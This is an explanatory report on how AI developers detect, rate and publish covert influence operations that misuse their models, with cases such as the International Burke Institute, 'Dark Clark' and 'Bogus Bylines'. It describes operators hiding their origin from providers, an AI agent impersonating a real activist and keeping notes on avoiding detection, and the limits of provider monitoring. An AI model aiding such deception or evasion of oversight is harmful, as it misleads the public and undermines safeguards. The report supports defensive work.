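# How AI model providers detect and report covert influence operations, and what they should be required to do

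## What a covert influence operation is and what a model provider can see of it

A covert influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and commercial firms hired by clients run such operations. Social media companies have long looked for them because the fake accounts are on their platforms. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began publishing its findings in 2017. According to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it has so far found networks from 81 countries, targeting at least 135 countries. Meta recognised some use of generative AI by every network in that report, from profile photos to automated production of posts and video.

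A model provider runs an AI model for other people to use, through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model). It can see what users do with the model, and it can cut them off. Since 2024 several providers have published threat reports, largely by choice and on their own terms, describing misuse they found and acted on. What anyone can reasonably ask of these companies depends a good deal on how much of an operation they can see.

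### What makes an operation covert

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". This definition depends on concealment, regardless of whether the content is false or which side the operator takes. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) similarly notes that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if real supporters shared it. Meta still acts against false identities and coordination, which it calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior", regardless of what the accounts post or whether the people behind them are foreign or domestic.

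A state broadcaster that argues its government's case under its own name is making open propaganda, which viewers can discount. A party that gets hundreds of volunteers to post the same slogan is campaigning, so long as the volunteers are real and do not hide whom they work for. Someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith is mistaken but conceals nothing.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. Meta traced one network to ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded, and found it promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans. This was an influence operation because the sponsor was hidden. Meta also removed a network, run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, that used invented journalists to argue for supporting Ukraine's military.

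A model provider might receive a request for three paragraphs against NATO from a student, a party worker or a propagandist in Moscow, and the text could be identical in each case. To identify the propagandist, the provider needs evidence other than the opinion expressed.

### The International Burke Institute

On 25 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

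The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, others from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users but posted little except the institute's articles. The operators also had ChatGPT write replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute's channel. One operator produced German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of what those channels were doing.

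ChatGPT played little further part. The institute had registered its website in February 2025 and filled it with articles and country reports, and OpenAI found that its models had generated neither. Its investigators looked at 36 articles linked to the site's listed experts and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere on the internet. Some carried the wrong name. For example, a paper on migration by Kate Hooper and two co-authors at the Migration Policy Institute appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science. Other pages read like machine translation. One referred to Germany's three-party government as the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light where the German nickname is *Ampelkoalition*.

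The site's main product was the Burke Sovereignty Index, which scores nearly 200 countries in seven areas. OpenAI describes the index as a means of praising Russia and denigrating the West. However, *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026), an investigation for the Czech outlet investigace.cz, lists the United States first in the ranking, followed by China, Switzerland and Russia. The slant is easier to find in the reports that cite the scores. One report described President Trump arriving in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world and leaving after a "voluntary reduction in autonomy".

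The operation seems to have attracted little attention. Typical posts got few views and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers, though the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed the pages and about 200 followed the Instagram profiles, after about $6,400 in advertising. That is around $16 per follower if the ads were meant to gain followers.

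Reporters then asked the scholars about the institute, a step that neither company's account mentions. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, a Fortune report by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), quotes Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University denying any association with the institute, although the site had posted an article of hers. Another listed author learned of her listing only when Fortune called. Two of the experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the council's current or former experts on the list. None of them had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, gave Šlerka the same answer.

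The institute rejects the accusation. In a statement that The Jerusalem Post reported, it said it publishes original research and credits its sources in full. After OpenAI's report came out, the site quietly replaced Kate Howell's name with Kate Hooper's.

These checks show that the institute borrowed names and articles, but not who runs it. OpenAI found online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but said it could not determine how they relate to the operators in Russia. Ynetnews' *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* reports Der Spiegel's finding that online evidence links the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to the Russian foreign ministry. Šlerka obtained a leaked plan from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US and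 EU sanctions for influence operations, that proposed a think tank in Israel with Israeli founders. Its metadata is dated 28 December 2024, less than two months before the institute's domain was registered. But Šlerka found no evidence that the agency runs the institute and no shared technical infrastructure, so the plan is only suggestive evidence of a link.

The summary above Brandt's article also overstates the role of AI. It says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, including its papers and index, which OpenAI's account contradicts. OpenAI caught the advertising for a website that other people or tools had made.

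### Who sees what

Only OpenAI had the prompts. An instruction to remove traces of Russian from an English comment isn't visible in the finished comment. The instruction isn't proof by itself, since many honest people want their English to sound native. It is stronger evidence when it comes through a VPN from a country where the service is unavailable, and from an account that also writes as several supposedly unrelated people. A provider holds the prompts, uploaded files and account details, along with the history that links a German Telegram channel to an Israeli think tank. Much of this record exists before anyone publishes anything.

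A provider knows much less about text once it leaves the chat window. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) says the company does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. A provider also does not see what operators do with a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian-origin operation that used other companies' AI tools to make its videos. Something similar may have happened in the Burke case. Meta found Instagram personas with AI-generated videos of nonexistent analysts talking to the camera, but OpenAI's account does not mention these videos, and neither company names the tool that made them.

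A distribution platform, meaning a social network, messaging service or site where the content reaches the public, sees how the content is distributed. Meta could count followers, connect accounts to one another and read the advertising bills, which the operators had paid in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales, but it could not read the prompts. Meta says that behaviour-based detection still works against operations that use AI, and that it identified this year's networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Yet it found the Burke network only after reviewing information from OpenAI. One case does not refute Meta's general claim, but an operation with a few hundred followers produces very little behaviour to detect.

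Outside investigators have only public traces: the posts, the domain registration, archived copies of the site, and the originals of the copied articles. They cannot check the claim that the accounts very likely originated in Russia, because the evidence is in OpenAI's logs. They can pursue leads that the companies did not, as the calls to scholars and the leaked Moscow plan show. Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that AI companies have insight into activity that platforms and governments may not. That seems right about how an operation produces its material, but platforms are much better placed to see how people receive it.

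### Between the developer and the person typing

OpenAI could see a lot in this case because the operators used ChatGPT itself. Often another company sits between the model developer and the end user. For example, an API customer might use the developer's model to build a marketing tool that drafts social media posts. The developer then receives requests from the tool's servers, under the tool's account. It may be able to read the text but not know who typed it, from which country, or which requests came from the same person. The marketing company may know those things but have nobody whose job is to look for influence operations.

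Sometimes the API customer is the operator. Meta removed a network of more than 1,200 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to a commercial operation in Israel. The operation had connected an AI platform's API to clusters of fake accounts so that they could comment automatically on its own posts and make them look popular. The customer can also be a victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who stole API keys, the credentials that identify a paying customer's software, and used one of them for roughly three weeks. These intruders were data thieves, but a propagandist with a stolen key would look the same to the provider, at least at first, because the requests would arrive in an innocent company's name.

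In each of these arrangements, the model runs on a machine that the operator does not control. But some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some operators already run these models on their own hardware, so they send no prompts to anyone and have no account that could be banned, and the developer cannot see how they use the model. A hosting service can also run open-weight models on its own machines for paying customers. The host can then see the accounts and prompts, but the developer usually can't see either. Whether anyone can monitor the use of an open-weight model therefore depends on whose computer it runs on. However the operator makes the posts, they still have to go up on a platform.

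### How far an operation spreads

A provider can see a post being made but sees little of how people respond to it, so it needs another way to judge how much an operation mattered. OpenAI uses the scale from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published in 2020. The scale is meant to compare operations on evidence that investigators can observe as soon as the content is up: how many platforms it is on, how many communities it has reached, and who has repeated it. The invented examples in the table follow a single fake ranking of countries up the scale.

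| Category | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Fake accounts pass the ranking around one circle of like-minded Telegram users |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | The same circle also posts it on X and Facebook, and nobody new picks it up |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities | Students, investors and football fans share it on X, Facebook and Telegram |
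| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper prints the ranking as genuine research |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A presidential candidate quotes it in a debate |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | A ministry cancels an agreement because of the country's score |

OpenAI put the Burke operation at the lower end of Category Three. None of the five operations in its May 2024 report had scored above Two. Such ratings can go out of date quickly. In October, Šlerka reported that the sovereignty index and several of the institute's studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. If those outlets repeated the material as genuine, the operation would belong in Category Four under Nimmo's definitions, one step above the rating most news coverage relied on.

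The categories also don't measure audience size. A Telegram channel with 20,000 subscribers may stay in Category One, while a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six even if few people read it.

The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Brookings presents this as a convenience, since analysts can gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, defines influence more strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation, and treats reach as at best an intermediate variable. That comparison is the right one in principle, but analysts can't make it from a provider's logs or a platform's follower counts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, raises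 a narrower objection, that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral but is less suited to others. The Burke Institute may well be one of those others, because its operators planted fabricated papers on academic hosting sites, where researchers can find and cite them even if they never had an audience on Facebook.

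## What AI developers have reported since 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft published OpenAI's first account of state-backed misuse, which concerned hackers. OpenAI's first report on influence operations followed in May. By then it had disrupted five operations in three months, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and it saw no sign that its models had meaningfully increased their audiences. According to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, the Chinese network Spamouflage used the models for the mundane task of debugging code for a website aimed at Chinese dissidents, and some of its posts drew replies only from its own fake accounts. The Israeli operation was traced to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv.

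OpenAI has since published reports every few months. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), published that February, included two cases that appeared to come from China. In "Peer Review" the operators wrote marketing material for a tool that monitors social media. In "Sponsored Discontent" they wrote short comments for X and long articles critical of the United States, and placed the articles on Latin American news sites, sometimes as paid content. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and was by then OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that his team could not have connected the comments to the articles without seeing the operators' use of AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

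OpenAI's June 2025 report covered ten malicious campaigns, including scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it disrupted at least 10 malicious AI campaigns* (2025) places four of them in China. One of the four flooded a Taiwanese board game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party with hostile comments, then produced an article about the backlash. In October, OpenAI reported the return of "Stop News", a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) described a small Chinese network that posted accusations that Vietnam was harming the environment in the South China Sea.

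Reports became more frequent in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, described four influence cases, including China's "cyber special operations". In June, OpenAI reported two more Chinese clusters, one of which campaigned against data centres in the United States. An account in the other had posted images that "Nine-emdash Line" accounts also used, but OpenAI considered the overlap too slight to prove a connection. OpenAI reported on the International Burke Institute in August and on two further operations in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), that brought OpenAI's total to 30 in two and a half years, or about one a month.

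Anthropic published its first threat report later, in March 2025. It included one influence case, a network that worked for paying clients. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes nine. The table compares OpenAI's first report on influence operations with the four reports the two companies have published since June 2026.

| Report | Influence cases | Origins and firms named | Breakout Scale rating |
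|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 | 5 | Russia (2), China, Iran, Israel (Stoic) | None above Two |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | China | One for the data-centre campaign; no meaningful breakout by either |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 1 | Russia | Lower end of Three |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 9 | Russia (2), Iran, the United Arab Emirates, France (LKM Company), Türkiye (BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri), Bangladesh, Kenya, an exiled Iranian opposition movement | One to Four, with one case unrated |
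| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2 | Russia, Iran | Five for the Russian operation; Four for the Iranian articles, Two for the Iranian comments |

The companies differ in the leads they give other investigators. Anthropic published indicators for most of its cases, but some were more useful than others. For an operation in Malaysia, it listed domains, server addresses, code repositories and account names. For one in Bangladesh, it could offer little beyond the names of scripts and the format of their output, because it had not identified all the channels that carried the videos. OpenAI's October report named the Russian front organisation and its invented director, but none of the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, some of which reporters identified within hours.

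### Developers that publish less, or nothing

Google and Microsoft report differently from OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, Google's threat analysts described how state-backed groups used its Gemini models, sorting the activity by country instead of by operation. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of the use by influence operators. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic provides a comparable proportion, but outsiders can't use a country total to look up a specific operation. Microsoft's analysts write mainly about operations they observe across the internet, and much less about customers of Microsoft's own models. Meta also develops models, but it reports in its role as a social media company.

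xAI, Mistral and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, do not appear to publish anything comparable. An operation that relies on their models will therefore usually become public only if it also uses a company that does report, or if a platform or journalist catches it. The published record is mostly a record of what happens on ChatGPT and Claude.

### "Dark Clark"

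On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned one cluster of accounts from Russia and another from Iran. It called the Russian operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It recruited people in the region, who did real research in good faith, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians. Most of the centre's output was original, unlike the Burke Institute's.

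The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They discussed pay scales and whom to hire and fire, which persuaded OpenAI that they controlled the centre and were not merely observing it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI saw them make campaign material in only a minority of cases, but this included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings that were very specific to the places they targeted. In one fake recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which the operators released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this.

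Johnson and Bot Mutiny both report that OpenAI put the operation in Category Five, higher than any it had disrupted before. The main reason for the rating seems to be a school event in Peru. The operators told their superior that in May they had posed as the regional education authority and written to schools in Lima, instructing them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a wartime Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet, Extra, covered one such event. A Polish news report picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

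A single politician is enough for Category Five. The school event and the politician's reaction are on public record. The claim that the email caused the event is harder to check, because it comes from the operators' own reporting, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Johnson attributes the high rating to the fact-checks and official denials that the forgeries provoked. Those are good evidence that people had heard the stories, but Nimmo's definition of Category Five does not mention them. NPR's explanation fits the definition better.

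OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a Russian agency, but noted that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. Politology reportedly succeeded the influence business of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. A month earlier, Anthropic had linked a Claude user in the Central African Republic to Politology. Asking about an organisation is weak evidence of working for it, but the fact that investigators at two companies found the same name in separate logs adds some support.

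### "Bogus Bylines"

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They also used it to draft emails in which the supposed journalists pitched the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published under the seven names between July 2025 and October 2026.

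Antoniuk describes the outlets as mostly small and midsize publications on international affairs, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. NPR named two outlets, the British site Middle East Monitor and the American progressive site Daily Kos. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, and has since taken down their author pages. The Daily Kos persona posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff do not review before publication, so the count of 100 includes posts that no editor approved as well as articles that editors accepted.

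The same operators also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. Bot Mutiny therefore gives the operation two ratings, Four for the articles and Two for the comments. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm acting for a client, but could identify neither the firm nor the client.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI mattered more in the Iranian operation than in the Russian one. The Russians used it to reduce their paperwork, and it helped get them caught. With AI, the Iranians could produce English good enough for legitimate outlets to print, which Linvill thinks a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

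### Staff of Russian state media

Anthropic removed four Claude accounts whose users produced material for Russian state outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova turned local news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles, which appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and were published by the news agency RIA Novosti. A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service. An employee of a state-owned outlet drafted tickers, captions and voice-over scripts from material that included statements by Russia's defence ministry and foreign intelligence service, and at least one of these aired. Investigators found a post by Sputnik Africa on X that exactly matched text Claude had generated.

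Sputnik and RT publish under their own names, so most of what they do is open propaganda. The operators in this case acted covertly by disguising where claims came from. They passed one story through a chain of outlets so that it seemed independently confirmed. The contractor also fed a Telegram channel that posed as local commentary. In one exchange, after Claude marked claims as unverified, the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

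Anthropic gave this case no Breakout rating. The matches it found ranged from a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views to the broadcast copy, and it could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude. RT would have had its viewers anyway, so the size of its audience is a poor guide to what the model contributed. Claude mainly provided labour, allowing one staff member to do work that Anthropic judged would normally take a team of editors.

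The former Sputnik editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic argues that model providers can often stop an operation before it launches, because they see the planning. But its September report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 on, so this ban came at least two months after the vote.

### Three Iranian institutions

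In another case, Anthropic tied three accounts to three different Iranian propaganda bodies. One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to the culture ministry and sends cultural attachés abroad. A second worked for the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory.

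The operators used Claude much as a government department would use a planning staff. Claude wrote doctrine manuals, campaign plans, databases of people to target and documents for ministers, including complete organisational plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. It also rewrote government intelligence bulletins for different audiences in six languages, and the operators hoped to reach 20. A central aim was to make official messages appear to originate with someone else. One user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". During the 2026 war, the operators attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including Brookings.

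Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were. Some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer. Public sources confirmed the roles of several people involved. This is much stronger evidence for naming a state body than the search history in the "Dark Clark" case.

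Anthropic placed the operation in Category Three because its content appeared on several platforms, including channels supporting the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service. The command room's content network also paid for campaigns across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. These audiences may be large, but many people in them probably already agreed with the message.

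### What operators use the models for

Influence operators use AI models for more than writing posts, which was a minor use in "Dark Clark". The users behind the Chinese accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) generated social media content, but they also asked for automation code and wrote internal reports on their work. Anthropic found operators who drew up employment contracts with clauses on editorial loyalty and had Claude design the criteria for ranking their staff. Operators in nearly every case asked for translation and for help making text sound natural. For example, a Kenyan operator who requested political tweets in batches of exactly 50 had already decided what they should argue and wanted them to look spontaneous.

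According to Antoniuk, OpenAI said its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" with some of the work made easier. That description seems fair for those two cases, but it fits some of Anthropic's less well. One person in rural Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" that requested Bengali news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 image prompts. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Other scripts scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

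Another group, which Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition movement MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts while posing as him. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts never realised. The group ran its work through a shared AI agent. The agent kept files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, so it could continue without a person directing each session. An older operation could have hired someone to impersonate the activist, but it would have struggled to combine this with profiles of people inside Iran, which the group built by scraping more than 500 social media channels.

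### Influence for hire

AI developers have reported influence operations by commercial firms throughout this period, from Stoic in 2024 to the unidentified company that may have run "Bogus Bylines". The largest by output is LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Anthropic traced roughly 70 fake local news sites to it, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts used to comment on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different readers, which is more consistent with contract work than with political conviction.

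BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. It combined about a thousand fake X accounts with census data and voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One request was for a million artificial views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The company also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

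Clients who hire a firm to run an influence operation are harder to identify. Anthropic could name LKM but not its customers, although the many articles that favoured the Congolese government suggested a client with a stake in that government's conflict with Rwanda. In the "Bogus Bylines" case, OpenAI could name neither the contractor nor its client.

Anthropic lists influence sold as a service first among the trends it reports. Firms that sell this service appear in more of the published cases than in 2024. It is less clear whether the trade itself has grown, because AI developers choose which cases to publish and some firms appear more than once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links one of Anthropic's cases to an operation that OpenAI had already reported under the name "A2Z", so adding the two companies' totals would count some operations twice.

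### How far the operations reached

Most operations reached very few people. Of the eight cases that Anthropic rated, one was in Category One, three were in Category Two, three were in Category Three, and one, the radio operation in the Central African Republic, was in Category Four. LKM's thousands of articles drew little observable engagement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) reported no meaningful breakout by either Chinese cluster.

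The middle ratings may be unreliable. A Three requires an operation to reach several communities as well as several platforms. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but also said it had found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. That sounds like a Two, the rating Anthropic gave the MEK-linked group for posting on several platforms through its own outlets. The same doubt applies to the rating of the Iranian institutions. Comparing cases therefore requires looking at the evidence for each rating as well as the number.

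OpenAI concludes from its cases that operations tend to reach further when they place stories in real media outlets than when they rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, and it fits the exceptions, including the Peruvian school, the Iranian articles and Russian state broadcasting. But the pattern is partly a product of the scale, since an article in a real outlet can earn a Four even if hardly anyone reads it. Johnson notes that the "Bogus Bylines" articles often drew few comments or reactions. Readership figures from the outlets would be better evidence than any rating, but none of the companies has published them.

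### Whose governments appear

Russia, China and Iran dominate OpenAI's reports. Anthropic has reported a more varied set of actors, including officials of the United Arab Emirates, whose government is on good terms with Washington. Anthropic linked them with high confidence to an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts and set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, specifying that neither speech should mention the UAE, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. In a separate operation in Kenya, tweets praised a sitting minister. Anthropic thought it was plausible that the operator was aligned with the ruling coalition, but did not establish this.

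Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, both American companies, has published a case about an operation by the US government. OpenAI's stated aim partly explains its choice of cases. The *June 2026 Threat Report* describes that aim as helping others to disrupt "attempts by foreign threat actors" to manipulate debate and weaken democratic institutions, which does not cover operations by US agencies.

In 2022 Meta reported that it had removed a network of fake accounts and linked it to people associated with the US military, so an American company can publish such a finding about its own government. No model provider has reported an equivalent. US agencies may have stopped running these operations, or may use models on systems that the developers cannot see. The developers may not have looked, or may have found something and not disclosed it. Their publications don't show which explanation is correct.

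### Notable cases and missing totals

Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. OpenAI also publishes selected case studies. Neither company reports how many suspected operations it investigated, how many it confirmed or what share it left out. The rise from one influence case in Anthropic's first report to nine in its latest could reflect more operations, more investigators or a decision to write longer reports.

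The finding that these operations reached few people is therefore hard to generalise. If the companies publish their most striking cases, the unpublished ones are probably smaller, but the operations they never found could be better than any of these. Many of the operators in the reports were careless. The Iranian officials named their employers, and the Russians behind "Dark Clark" used ChatGPT to write up their deceptions for their boss. More disciplined operators would leave less evidence to find. When OpenAI's first influence report came out, Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into it. His warning still applies thirty operations later, because the companies have published more cases but not the totals that would show how representative they are.

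## Finding an operation among a provider's users

A provider looking for influence operations has to find a few accounts among many millions, most of which belong to people writing emails, code and homework. OpenAI and Anthropic describe much the same process. After something draws attention to an account, investigators look for others that behave like it, then read the conversations and search the internet for the text the model wrote. Neither company publishes how often these steps fail.

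### Where leads come from

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The basic detection tool is a classifier, a program that scores an exchange for signs of a banned use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), its classifiers check both what users ask and what Claude answers. Since a single exchange may contain little evidence, Anthropic also uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries. Anthropic gives click farms as an example of a harm this can reveal. The model has a list of potential harms to look for, and instructions to flag any other overtly harmful use. Human reviewers then read the conversations that look worst.

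Outsiders supply leads too. Two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with a tip. The All Eyes on Wagner project, which investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to the network in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. A warning from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to OpenAI's service led Anthropic to the Kenyan account. Anthropic credits internal detections for another two cases and its own investigations for the remaining five, but mostly doesn't explain what prompted those investigations. A lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate "No Bell", a probably Russian operation that placed articles on African news sites.

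Providers can also use old cases to find operations. When "Stop News" returned in 2025, it was still writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets OpenAI had described a year earlier. Anthropic builds new automated detections from the behaviour it sees in each case, partly because it expects some banned operators to come back, including the one in Bangladesh. This is sensible, but it mainly helps providers find operations that resemble the ones they already know.

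### Why one prompt rarely reveals an operation

Suppose someone asks a model for ten short comments praising a mayor's new bus lanes, each in a different voice. A campaign volunteer might want ten drafts to choose from, while someone running an influence operation might post them from ten fake accounts. The deception happens after the text leaves the provider's service, so the prompt may contain no sign of it.

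OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It says it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. The Kenyan case shows how little a request's wording can help, because the operator used the same template for political tweets and for promoting retail brands. A classifier for political content would have missed the retail work, and a classifier for the template might have flagged many marketing agencies.

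Searching by topic runs into the same problem. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used a tool that groups conversations by subject to look for abuse it had not anticipated. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model picked out conversations about US politics and voting, the tool grouped them, and staff reviewed the groups. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Its rules prohibited political campaigning, so those removals were correct, but most of them would probably have been false positives in a search for covert operations alone.

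*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about what the public can see. AI-run accounts can write in different voices and join a conversation at different times while promoting the same narrative, so each account looks ordinary. The paper therefore simulates whole campaigns, with up to 100,000 agents, instead of testing single messages. The point about accounts looking ordinary is a premise of the simulation, not a result, but it fits what investigators at the companies report.

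### Grouping accounts by behaviour

Comparing many accounts may reveal patterns that a single prompt hides. Tamkin and colleagues describe a case in which a large number of accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that their activity was coordinated, and removed them. Their tool compares conversations by meaning rather than exact wording, so it can group requests that a simple text search would miss.

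Investigators combine several such signals to identify influence operations. The users behind the two Chinese clusters in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs and asked for comments in English. Many people do all of these things. But users in one cluster also asked to sound like Americans from a variety of backgrounds, and uploaded a report on setting up social media accounts that platforms would not detect. Users in the other cluster asked for fixed numbers of short, colloquial comments, and one called the accounts that posted them a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The uploaded report and the "water army" remark are much stronger evidence of an influence operation than the language or the VPN.

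*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) proposes unusual consistency as another signal. When a model plays a political persona, it keeps the same stance and rhetoric across conversations, with less variation than is normal by the paper's standard. Accounts that stay this consistent over time might therefore deserve a closer look, and a provider can readily check because it has the conversations. However, committed activists also repeat themselves, so consistency is more useful as a reason to investigate than as evidence of an operation.

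The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of an operation, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. Anthropic connected roughly 70 fake news sites of the French agency LKM to a single operator account. To readers, the sites looked like separate newsrooms, each with its own journalists. The operator asked for a fixed format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, much as a legitimate agency might when ordering web copy.

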